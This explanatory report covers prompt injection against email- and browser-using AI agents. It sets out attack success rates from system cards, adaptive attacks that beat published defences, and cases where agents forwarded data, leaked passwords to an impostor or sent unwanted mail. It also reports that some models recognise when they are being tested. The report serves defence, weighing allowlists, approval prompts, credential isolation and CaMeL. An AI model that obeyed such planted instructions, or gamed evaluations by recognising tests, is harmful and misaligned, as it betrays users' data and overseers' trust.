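AI companies replace their models every few months, so some of the agents described so far are already out of date. Developers usually publish a system card with each new model, which reports tests of its abilities and safety, often including prompt injection. In 2024, the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that Wallace and colleagues used for comparison resisted some planted instructions but obeyed many others. By October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted about 97% of planted instructions in the company's own tests. These results show that resistance has improved, but we can't tell by how much because the tests were different.

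A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to fool. In DECEPTICON, dark patterns steered larger models more often than smaller ones. Newer models' gains against prompt injection probably come more from training on attacks, as in OpenAI's IH-Challenge, than from greater ability.

### Gains from one model to the next

The fairest comparisons put an old and a new model through the same test. Digital Applied (2026) reports one from the system card for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. An adaptive attacker made 200 attempts at each coding scenario and succeeded in 0.41% of them against Fable 5 and 2.09% against the older Opus 4.8, a reduction of about four-fifths.

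Mythos 5, the same model with looser safeguards, also had the best result Anthropic had seen on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems. But on Anthropic's safety tests for coding and computer use, it scored between Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview, so an older model did better.

OpenAI reports indirect attacks separately from direct ones, in which the user tries to override higher-ranking instructions. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in August 2026 against about 0.05% of direct attacks from GPT-Red, a model OpenAI had trained to attack other models. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against its sister model Terra and 2.94% against Luna.

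In October OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, which means it failed 0.01% and 2.87% of the time (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If OpenAI used the same tests both times, direct failures fell by about 80% in two months and indirect failures by only about a quarter. The new Sol resisted indirect attacks only slightly better than the old Luna did.

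The password-reset email is an indirect attack, so the slower improvement against such attacks is the one that matters for an agent that reads email. It may be harder to train models to resist them because, unlike direct attacks, they often don't contradict any higher-ranking instruction.

Newer models also did better in other comparisons, which are reported in less detail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reports, based partly on a new benchmark, that Claude Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6.

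Anthropic calls Claude Fable 5.1 its most robust model so far on an external benchmark for indirect injection (*System Card*, September 2026). However, it ran its prompt injection tests with a safeguard from its products switched on, a classifier that can block a request and pass it to the older Opus 4.8 to answer. An attack could therefore fail because Fable 5.1 resisted it, because the classifier caught it or because Opus 4.8 resisted it.

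Newer models can also get worse in some respects. In an automated audit, Mythos 5.1, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1, was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. Willison's imaginary email and the request from "Dan" that fooled Pinchy both relied on such claims. The audit didn't test emails from strangers, so it doesn't establish that Mythos 5.1 would fall for either.

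A model that refuses more harmful requests than another in one setting may refuse fewer in a different setting. When Anthropic's testers posed as malicious users, Opus 5 refused 94% of harmful computer-use tasks and Mythos 5.1 refused 86%, but Opus 5 refused only 84% of harmful coding requests while Mythos 5.1 refused 90%. These requests came from the user, so the tests don't measure how well a model resists instructions in the emails it reads.

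In November 2026, OpenAI saw regressions in GPT-6.2's resistance to jailbreaking by users, so it adjusted when GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol refuse high-risk requests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, writes that this partly solved the problem. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had, which makes its safety scores harder to interpret.

A good score for one version is therefore weak evidence that the next will score well. The figures for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Sol may not hold for Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which both came out in November.

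### The setting can matter more than the model

How well Claude Opus 4.6 resists prompt injection depends on where it works, according to figures VentureBeat took from Anthropic's February 2026 system card. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, even without safeguards outside the model. When the agent operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

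One possible reason is that an agent working through a screen does everything by clicking and typing, so a button planted by an attacker looks much like the buttons the task requires. In a constrained coding environment, fewer actions are useful to an attacker. An organisation that saw only the coding result would badly underestimate the risk of letting the same model operate a computer.

A later Claude model did worse in a web browser. According to VentureBeat, an adaptive attacker succeeded in 31.5% of its attempts across 129 browser environments without safeguards. Anthropic also tested the model in three other settings and acknowledged that it did worse on coding than Opus 4.7.

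OpenAI had published a robustness score of 0.963 for one of its models, which implies that 3.7% of attacks succeeded. VentureBeat warns against comparing this with Anthropic's 31.5% for Claude. OpenAI's score came from known attacks in one setting, while Anthropic's attacker could adapt to what the model did. Claude's rate is more than eight times as high at least partly because it faced a harder test.

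When Google launched Gemini 3, it said the model was more resistant to prompt injection but gave no figure. Its safety report covered deliberate attacks on the model in several areas, but not prompt injection. There is therefore no launch figure to compare Gemini 4 with.

### Defences that failed against adaptive attacks

A model can do well against known attacks and still fail when someone designs an attack for it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested this on 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, including spotlighting, StruQ, a version of SecAlign, and the "sandwich" defence, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero for most of these defences.

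The researchers attacked the defences with methods that adjust to the target. One was gradient descent, which uses the model's internal calculations to find which wording changes would help the attack most. The others were reinforcement learning, random search and human testing. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The human testers, more than 500 of whom competed online, beat every defence they faced.

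These results help explain why SecAlign looked strong in Russinovich's tests, where a program revised each attack at most six times. A more determined attacker can keep revising an attack until it works.

Nasr and colleagues didn't test whether the models of late 2026 resist better than earlier ones. Their attackers also had advantages that a stranger sending an email usually lacks. Gradient descent needs access to the model's internal numbers, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep private, and the sender of an email may never learn how the agent responded. So the 90% figure is closer to a worst case than to a forecast for an ordinary inbox. But it is a good reason to distrust near-perfect scores on fixed attacks, such as GPT-5 Mini's 100% on one of OpenAI's tests after IH-Challenge training.

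The better evidence in IH-Challenge is its test with human attackers, who could revise their messages. The training cut the attackers' success rate by about two-thirds, but they still succeeded on about one task in nine.

### An agent that received 4,000 hostile emails

In February 2026, the developer Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI agent called Fiu an email address, posted the address on the technology forum Hacker News and challenged readers to make the agent reveal a secret file. Within three days, about 1,600 people had sent 4,000 emails. Irarrázaval reports in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (2026) that none of them got the secret.

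Like Pinchy, Fiu ran on OpenClaw. Its model was Claude Opus 4.6, and its 15 lines of security instructions told it never to reveal the file or other credentials, and never to change its own files, run code or send data elsewhere at an email sender's request. Some senders tried blunt commands, which failed at once. Others posed as an administrator, invented an emergency or a compliance audit, or wrote in French, Spanish or Italian. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes. Irarrázaval thought that fake support tickets and other requests that looked legitimate came closer to working.

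He concludes that clear instructions and a capable model can stop basic attacks. The result supports that and usefully counters the idea that any agent with an inbox will obey any stranger. If the emails had been 4,000 independent attempts, a true success rate of 0.075% would have given about a 95% chance of at least one leak.

Fiu didn't judge each email independently, though. After a few hundred attacks, it began skipping messages that looked like earlier ones, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise. When someone congratulated it on reaching the top of Hacker News, it replied that the compliment might be an attempt to build rapport before asking for sensitive information. A real attacker would more likely send one message among ordinary mail, when the agent had no reason to be suspicious.

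Fiu's job was also unusually easy to do safely. Its instructions named the file it had to protect, and nobody who emailed it had a legitimate reason to see that file, so it lost nothing by refusing every request. Pinchy had to help colleagues who sometimes needed passwords and customer records, and it gave them to an impostor despite strict instructions. The two agents ran on different models, so their jobs may not explain all of the difference. Giving Fiu Pinchy's job, while keeping Fiu's model and instructions, would show how much of its resistance would remain when some requests are genuine.

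Most of the attacks were single attempts. Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker who exchanged 20 emails with the agent would be more dangerous than one who sent 20 variations at once. He would like to repeat the test with an agent that answers every message. He also expects weaker models to do worse.

### From one attempt to many

The earlier example of 100 emails, each with a 2% chance of working, follows a general formula. If *k* attempts each succeed independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

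1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

At *p* = 1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The table applies the formula to that rate and to some rates from system cards.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (GPT-5.6 Sol, direct attacks) | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 0.41% (Claude Fable 5, coding) | 4% | 34% | 98% |
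| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 2.87% (GPT-6 Sol, indirect attacks) | 25% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 17.8% (Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer) | 86% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

These numbers are illustrations rather than forecasts. TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's figures measure success in the company's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use. The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, which the results for Opus 4.6 contradict. At 17.8% per attempt, 200 independent attempts would almost certainly include at least one success, but the measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%.

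The likely reason is that some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack always works on one task in ten and never on the other nine. The average success rate is 10%, so the formula predicts at least one success in 100 attempts more than 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who makes all 100 attempts on one randomly chosen task has only a 10% chance of succeeding, because repetition doesn't help on the tasks where the attack never works. Whenever success rates differ between tasks and attempts on each task are otherwise independent, applying the formula to the average rate overestimates the chance of at least one success.

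Attackers who learn from earlier attempts are more likely to succeed at least once. Suppose each of an attacker's first 50 attempts has a 1% chance of success, and what the attacker learns from them raises the chance to 5% for each of the next 50. The probability of at least one success in the 100 attempts is then about 95%, compared with 63% if the chance had stayed at 1%. The revised emails in AgentPhishing show that such learning can make a large difference, though the results for some agents hardly changed.

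An attacker may not care which agent is fooled. One message sent to 10,000 agents, with an average success rate of 1%, would fool 100 of them on average. If the agents all run the same model in the same scaffold, they will tend to fail on the same messages. Most messages might then fool almost none of them, while an occasional one fools thousands.

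## Limiting the harm when agents have email and browser access

An attacker who wants to fool thousands of agents with one message needs thousands of agents with access to something valuable, and two products launched in September 2026 now provide them. Meta's Muse can use other apps to send emails and make payments, according to Reuters' *Meta Launches Muse, Agent That Can Access Other Apps* (2026). The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal figures showing that, a few weeks after the launch, more than 3 million people were prompting Muse at least once a week and more than 4 million were using it in some way.

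OpenAI's agents, called Dots, each have their own cloud computer, so they keep working between chats (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). With the user's permission, they can read a connected inbox and fill in saved logins. In the US they can also pay at a shop's checkout, but the user must approve every purchase. On 2 December OpenAI extended Dots to its $20-a-month plan; personal accounts previously needed a plan starting at $100. ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers, including business customers (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). That is a rough upper limit on the number of Dots users, and the real number could be far lower.

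OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that notices a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. To do that, the Dot has to read the user's receipts, read a website that someone else controls and send a message to the shop.

### Three abilities that are dangerous together

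*Agentic Email* explains that an agent is in danger when it has access to private data, reads text from untrusted sources and can communicate with the outside world, a combination Willison calls the lethal trifecta. An agent without private data has nothing worth stealing, and a stranger can't instruct an agent that reads no untrusted text. If the agent can't send anything out, a stranger may still mislead it but won't receive the data.

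An ordinary inbox provides all three, because it holds private mail, accepts messages from anyone and can send replies. Outsiders are also gaining more ways to get text to agents. OpenAI plans to give Dots their own email addresses, and users will be able to copy a Dot into a scheduling thread. The agent will then read what everyone else in the thread writes.

The rule only protects against data theft. An agent that can't send anything may still delete the user's files at a stranger's request, and an agent with a payment card can lose money without revealing any secrets. Fowler accepts that removing one of the three abilities doesn't eliminate all the risk. The rule is still useful because the user or developer can apply it without knowing how easily the model is fooled.

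### Reading without sending

Suppose a user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, and one email tells the agent to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. If the agent has read-only access, its scaffold has no tool for sending or deleting mail. The model might still obey the email and write a forwarding call, but the scaffold couldn't execute it.

The email can still make the agent's summary misleading. It might cause the agent to describe a fraudulent invoice as urgent, as in the emails Barracuda found, and the user might then pay it.

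An agent can also leak data without sending an email. *How OpenAI Prevents URL-Based Data Exfiltration in ChatGPT AI Agents* describes how an attacker can trick a model into opening a web address that contains private information, such as a document's title. Whoever runs the website can then read that information in the request. Superhuman's assistant leaked emails in much the same way while apparently only writing a reply. OpenAI has responded with a check that lets users decide whether to proceed before an agent fetches a suspicious address.

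For this reason, the cautious user in *Agentic Email* also cut the agent off from the internet. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, is a milder restriction that reduces the ways an attack could send information outside the conversation.

An agent with no internet connection can sort mail and draft replies, but the user has to send each reply, and the agent can't request a refund for a television or even look up a train mentioned in an email. Fowler calls this arrangement far less capable than full agentic email, but says the loss may be worth accepting.

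OpenAI recommends using its Atlas browser's agent in logged-out mode for jobs that don't require the user's accounts, such as researching a holiday. A malicious page could still distort the research, but it couldn't make the agent send email from an account it isn't signed in to.

### A list of permitted recipients

A less drastic option is to let the agent send mail, but only to addresses the user has approved. The scaffold checks the recipient of each email before sending it and blocks any address the user hasn't approved. In the forwarded-inbox example, the model still tries to forward the mail, but the scaffold blocks it because the stranger's address isn't approved.

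The check has to be in the scaffold, and the agent must not be able to edit the list. Otherwise the stranger could use the email to tell the agent to add a new contact first. The list also has to cover every route by which data can leave, including trusted services such as the Google form through which Superhuman's emails leaked.

Even a perfect list of approved recipients doesn't stop harmful messages to people the user knows. OpenAI built an automated attacker to test its browser agent. The Decoder describes one attack this system found, in which a malicious email contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Most employees would put their boss on the list, so it usually wouldn't block such a letter. If a criminal took over a listed colleague's account, the agent could also send messages to the criminal.

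Lists of approved addresses work best for agents with few correspondents. An agent that files expense claims may need to email only one address, while an agent that answers customers regularly has to write to strangers. The Dot in OpenAI's example would need the user to approve the shop's address before it could request the refund. That is a small burden once a month, but not if it happens every hour.

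### Asking the user first

Many companies rely on the user's approval to limit harm. OpenAI often designs its agents to ask before they send an email or complete a purchase, and advises users to review the details before agreeing.

This should work well in the forwarded-inbox example. The user asked for a summary, so a request to approve sending the whole inbox to an unknown address would be alarming. But OpenAI also gives a harder example, in which a busy user asks an agent to respond to the emails that arrived overnight. One of those emails tricks the agent into finding the user's bank statements and sharing them with the attacker. Here the user expects the agent to send replies. If there are 20, the user has to read them all carefully enough to notice that one contains a bank statement, so the agent saves them little time.

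In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested how well people notice when their agent has been manipulated. (A different Li led the Reddit experiment.) The researchers gave 303 people realistic tasks to do with an agent's help, such as choosing the best job candidate or handling email, without telling them it was a security test. In five of the nine scenarios, the attack corrupted what the agent read; in three, its memory; and in one, its actions.

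Only 8.6% of participants perceived an attack, and only 2.7% correctly identified one, although 75.3% had felt confident that they could perceive the risks of AI. Technical experts were often more susceptible than other people. The researchers attribute this to experts concentrating on whether the agent was following a sound process and paying too little attention to what it produced.

These figures suggest that users can't be relied on to catch a manipulated agent by watching it work. But users would probably approve forwarding the inbox less often than the figures imply. Some of the attacks, such as a hidden note in a CV that biased the agent's hiring advice, were much harder to notice than a clear question about an unknown address. Participants were also playing roles, so they had less to lose than they would with their own mail.

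The design of the prompt also matters. Li and colleagues found that security warnings often made people trust the agent more, because they took the warnings as a sign of openness. The researchers recommend warnings that interrupt the user's work and are easy to check. For the forwarded inbox, a good prompt might show that the agent is about to send 400 messages to an address the user has never written to. A prompt that only asks whether the agent may "continue with email actions" would meet the approval requirement, but the user would learn almost nothing about what they were approving.

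Training users may not make up for poor prompts. More than 90% of the deceived participants said the experience had made them more cautious, but this was self-reported. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) cites a controlled study of 12,511 employees in which neither lectures nor interactive training significantly reduced the share who clicked on phishing links.

### Passwords the model never sees

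Developers can also keep passwords out of the model's context. 1Password describes how its software does this for Anthropic's Claude. The agent asks to sign in to a website and can give a short reason. The user sees the request in the 1Password desktop app and chooses which login to release. While 1Password enters the password and submits the form, the agent stops reading the page. If the submission fails, 1Password clears the form before the agent looks again.

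A model can't reveal a password it has never received, even if an email persuades it to try. 1Password also fills in a login only on a website that matches the one saved with it, so it would not have entered the password on the imitation document site that fooled Claude Opus 4.6 in 1Password's benchmark.

None of this stops the agent from forwarding the inbox, because the agent is already signed in to the email account when it reads the stranger's message. 1Password acknowledges that what an agent does after signing in depends on the agent's own safeguards. It also doesn't help if the agent forwards a password-reset email, because the thief doesn't need the old password.

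The inconvenience to the user is fairly small. The user has to approve each new session, and 1Password discards the released logins after nine hours at most. An agent that needs to sign in overnight has to wait until its user wakes up. 1Password treats the agent's stated reason as an unverified claim, but a user may trust it, and an agent that has been tricked can give a convincing reason without any intent to deceive.

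Dots can use 1Password or ChatGPT's own password manager. Muse also works without seeing real credentials. According to Mathrubhumi, it uses surrogate tokens in place of the user's real details.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

The safeguards described so far restrict what a fooled agent can do. Another approach prevents a stranger's text from reaching the part of the agent that chooses its actions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known example, CaMeL, developed by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich. CaMeL builds on Willison's earlier idea of giving the tools to one model and having another read the untrusted text.

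In CaMeL, the first model receives the user's request but none of the emails, and writes a short program. For the morning summary, the program would fetch the messages, summarise each one and display the results. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and produces the summaries. Ordinary software runs the program one step at a time. The stranger's instruction to forward the inbox reaches only the second model, and the program has no forwarding step, so the attack fails even if that model follows the instruction.

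A fixed program isn't enough when the task does involve sending something. If the user asks the agent to answer a friend's email, an attacker might try to change what goes into the reply. CaMeL therefore keeps a record of where each piece of data came from and who may read it. When the program combines two pieces, *a* and *b*, into a new one, *c*, the sources add up and the permitted readers shrink:

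sources(*c*) = sources(*a*) ∪ sources(*b*)

readers(*c*) = readers(*a*) ∩ readers(*b*)

Suppose only the user and the bank may read a bank statement, and only the user and a friend may read the friend's email. Only the user may read both documents, so only the user may read a reply that draws on both. A rule that checks this before sending would block such a reply to the friend or ask the user about it. This is more precise than a list of permitted recipients, since the friend can still receive replies that don't draw on the bank statement.

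The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for agents with tools such as email and calendars. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, while the same kind of system without the defence completed 84%, a net loss of about one in every 12 tasks that the undefended agent could do.

The loss is likely to be greater for open-ended work. If a user says "do whatever Maria asks in her email", the first model can't write a complete program, because it isn't allowed to read the email. Someone also has to write the rules about who may receive what information. And CaMeL doesn't stop the second model from producing a false summary, which may be enough for the attack to succeed.

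Later designs try to recover some of the lost usefulness. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, Microsoft, 2025) describes Fides, which also labels data by how secret and how trustworthy it is. Fides selectively hides information from the planning model, which increases the range of tasks it can do securely.

Browsers are harder to protect, because an agent usually has to see the screen before deciding where to click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Foerster and colleagues had a model write the whole plan in advance, with branches for the different screens it might meet. On a standard test of computer use, the system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could also alter a page to send the agent down the wrong branch of a legitimate plan. The strongest protection is therefore practical for routine email jobs,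 but for general browsing it still removes much of the agent's usefulness.

### A fake shop needs no command

Suppose the user sees an advertisement for a cheap watch and asks the agent to buy it. The shop is fake and will never send anything. As with the imitation Walmart that Guardio built, the website doesn't need to contain instructions to the agent, because the user has already told the agent to pay.

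| Safeguard | Email telling the agent to forward the inbox | Fake shop chosen by the user |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Stops the forwarding, but data may leak through links | Stops the purchase, along with every honest purchase |
| Permitted recipients | Stops mail to the outside address | Helps only if the user limits payments to known shops |
| User's approval | Works if the user reads the prompt | Weak, because the user already trusts the shop |
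| Hidden passwords | No effect once the agent is signed in | Withholds a saved login from an imitation site, but many shops don't require one |
| CaMeL | Leaves no forwarding step in the plan | No effect, because the plan is to buy the watch |

Asking the user to approve the payment would help little here, because the prompt would correctly show the watch, the advertised price and the name of the shop that the user picked. CaMeL wouldn't block the payment either, since it follows from the user's own request.

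Protecting against this kind of fraud requires information about the shop. ScamWorld's one-sentence warning made agents look for such information, and a service that reports the age of the shop's web address could supply more. An approval prompt showing that the shop's website was nine days old would give the user a reason to hesitate. A spending limit would cap the loss, but a criminal can set the price below the limit.

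### What better instructions can do

Changing an agent's instructions is easier than rebuilding the agent, but the results reported so far are mixed. SCAM's security instructions helped every model a great deal, but an impostor still obtained passwords under Varonis's strict configuration.

Litvak studied the question on a larger scale, testing 11 models with ten versions of the system message on 1,000 phishing emails and 1,000 harmless ones, for 220,000 decisions. For each email, the agent had to decide whether to go ahead with the links or block them. An AI model wrote the phishing emails around real malicious links from lists that people had checked.

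GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, let through less than 1% of the phishing emails when its system message put security first, but 97% when the message emphasised efficiency. A company that tells its assistant to be quick and helpful may therefore be removing most of its protection without knowing it.

A model that blocked every email would stop all the phishing, so the share of harmless emails it blocks matters too. The best instructions told the models to look for specific signs, above all whether the sender's domain matched the link's. With these instructions, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of the phishing emails and blocked 3.8% of the harmless ones.

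Half of the test emails were phishing, so the agent's blocks would be less reliable in an inbox where phishing is rarer. Suppose an inbox receives 1,000 emails, of which ten are phishing. At the same rates, the agent would block about nine of the ten and about 38 of the 990 harmless emails. Four out of five of the emails it blocked would then be harmless, and the user would have to search those for a missing receipt or invitation.

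The instructions also depended on a pattern that attackers can copy. In 98.4% of the harmless test emails, the sender and the link had the same domain. This is much less common in real mail, where colleagues often share links to outside services. Litvak then tried 73 phishing emails in which the attacker had registered one domain and used it for both. The optimised instructions lost up to half of their ability to catch phishing. Litvak found that models cited the matching domains as a good sign in 98% of their longer explanations for letting these emails through. The models were correctly following instructions that were wrong about what a match proves.

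Some models that had done well with general safety advice caught fewer phishing emails, by up to 19 percentage points, when told to look for particular signs, apparently because they stopped checking for anything else. Litvak also tried instructions that warned about matching domains. These increased the share of harmless emails blocked by between 2.6 and 65 percentage points, depending on the model, so a company can't copy a system message from one model to another and expect the same result.

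These were phishing emails written to fool people, and the agents only chose between two answers, so the study doesn't measure how well instructions protect against planted commands. It suggests that developers should test every change to the system message as carefully as a change of model. On ten especially difficult emails, even the best combination of model and instructions let most of the attacks through. Litvak concludes that agents probably need outside facts, such as the age of a domain, because an email's text isn't enough to determine whether it is legitimate.

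OpenAI advises users to give agents explicit instructions where possible, instead of a broad request such as dealing with the overnight mail. A narrow request makes an unrelated action easier to recognise, both for the agent and for the person approving it.

### Is layered protection good enough?

OpenAI calls prompt injection an open challenge for agent security and, according to The Decoder, admits that it may never be fully solved. Its critics don't expect the problem to disappear soon either, but they disagree with OpenAI about how much access an agent should have in the meantime.

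The argument for limiting access is that agents are vulnerable to malicious instructions because of how the models work. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune (2025) that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions". In the same article, Eriksen, another expert, called AI browsers fundamentally risky because users delegate authority to a system built without strong isolation or a clear permission model. On this view, training and filters make attacks succeed less often, but no one can guarantee how much less, since a new attack may be unlike any the developers tested. Removing a tool blocks every attack that depends on it, including new ones.

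Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, writes that any agent like Meta's Muse will make mistakes and will sometimes be attacked through the data it reads. Meta trained the model to be aware of prompt injection, then designed the rest of the system assuming that the training might fail. The agent runs in an isolated part of its cloud computer, while separate models outside that part inspect what goes into and out of the main model. Every interaction with the outside world passes through a program called Sentinel, which the agent can't override.

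Meta also pays outsiders to find weaknesses, including up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user. It expects these measures to make Muse's mistakes much rarer and less damaging. But in tests before the launch, prompt injections occasionally got past the guardrails, according to Mathrubhumi. Meta has also acknowledged that Muse Spark, the model behind its Meta AI assistant, is susceptible to adaptive attacks when it works as an agent.

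The argument for layers is partly arithmetical. Suppose a malicious email fools the model 3% of the time, a separate filter misses 10% of such emails and the user approves the resulting action half the time. If the three failures are independent, the attack succeeds with probability

0.03 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.0015

or 0.15%. Sent once to each of 3 million users, the email would fool about 90,000 agents with no protection beyond the model, and would do harm in about 4,500 cases with all three layers. That is a large improvement, and for many jobs it may be good enough. It would be little comfort to the 4,500, and an attacker can try more than once.

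The failures probably aren't independent, however. An email that fools the model tends to look like ordinary work, which also makes it harder for a tired user to catch. Gupta and Tembey's detector results suggest that it is harder for a filter to catch too. If the filter missed half of the emails that fooled the model and users approved 90% of the resulting actions, the success rate would be 1.35%, nine times as high.

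A limit enforced by the scaffold doesn't depend on whether the email looks convincing. Muse has some limits of this kind, such as keeping real credentials away from the agent. The practical choice is usually which actions to leave to the model's judgement and which to restrict through the scaffold.

The harm a mistake could cause is a sensible guide to how strict the safeguards should be. A Dot that watches apartment listings can reasonably rely on training and filters, since the worst likely result is a bad recommendation. Forwarding mail to a new address can't be undone, so it should have a firm limit or require a prompt that the user will actually read. Users can also send their password-reset messages to a separate email account that the agent can't open. The agent would then need help whenever a website sent a sign-in code there, but no message in the main inbox could get it to reveal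 the resets.
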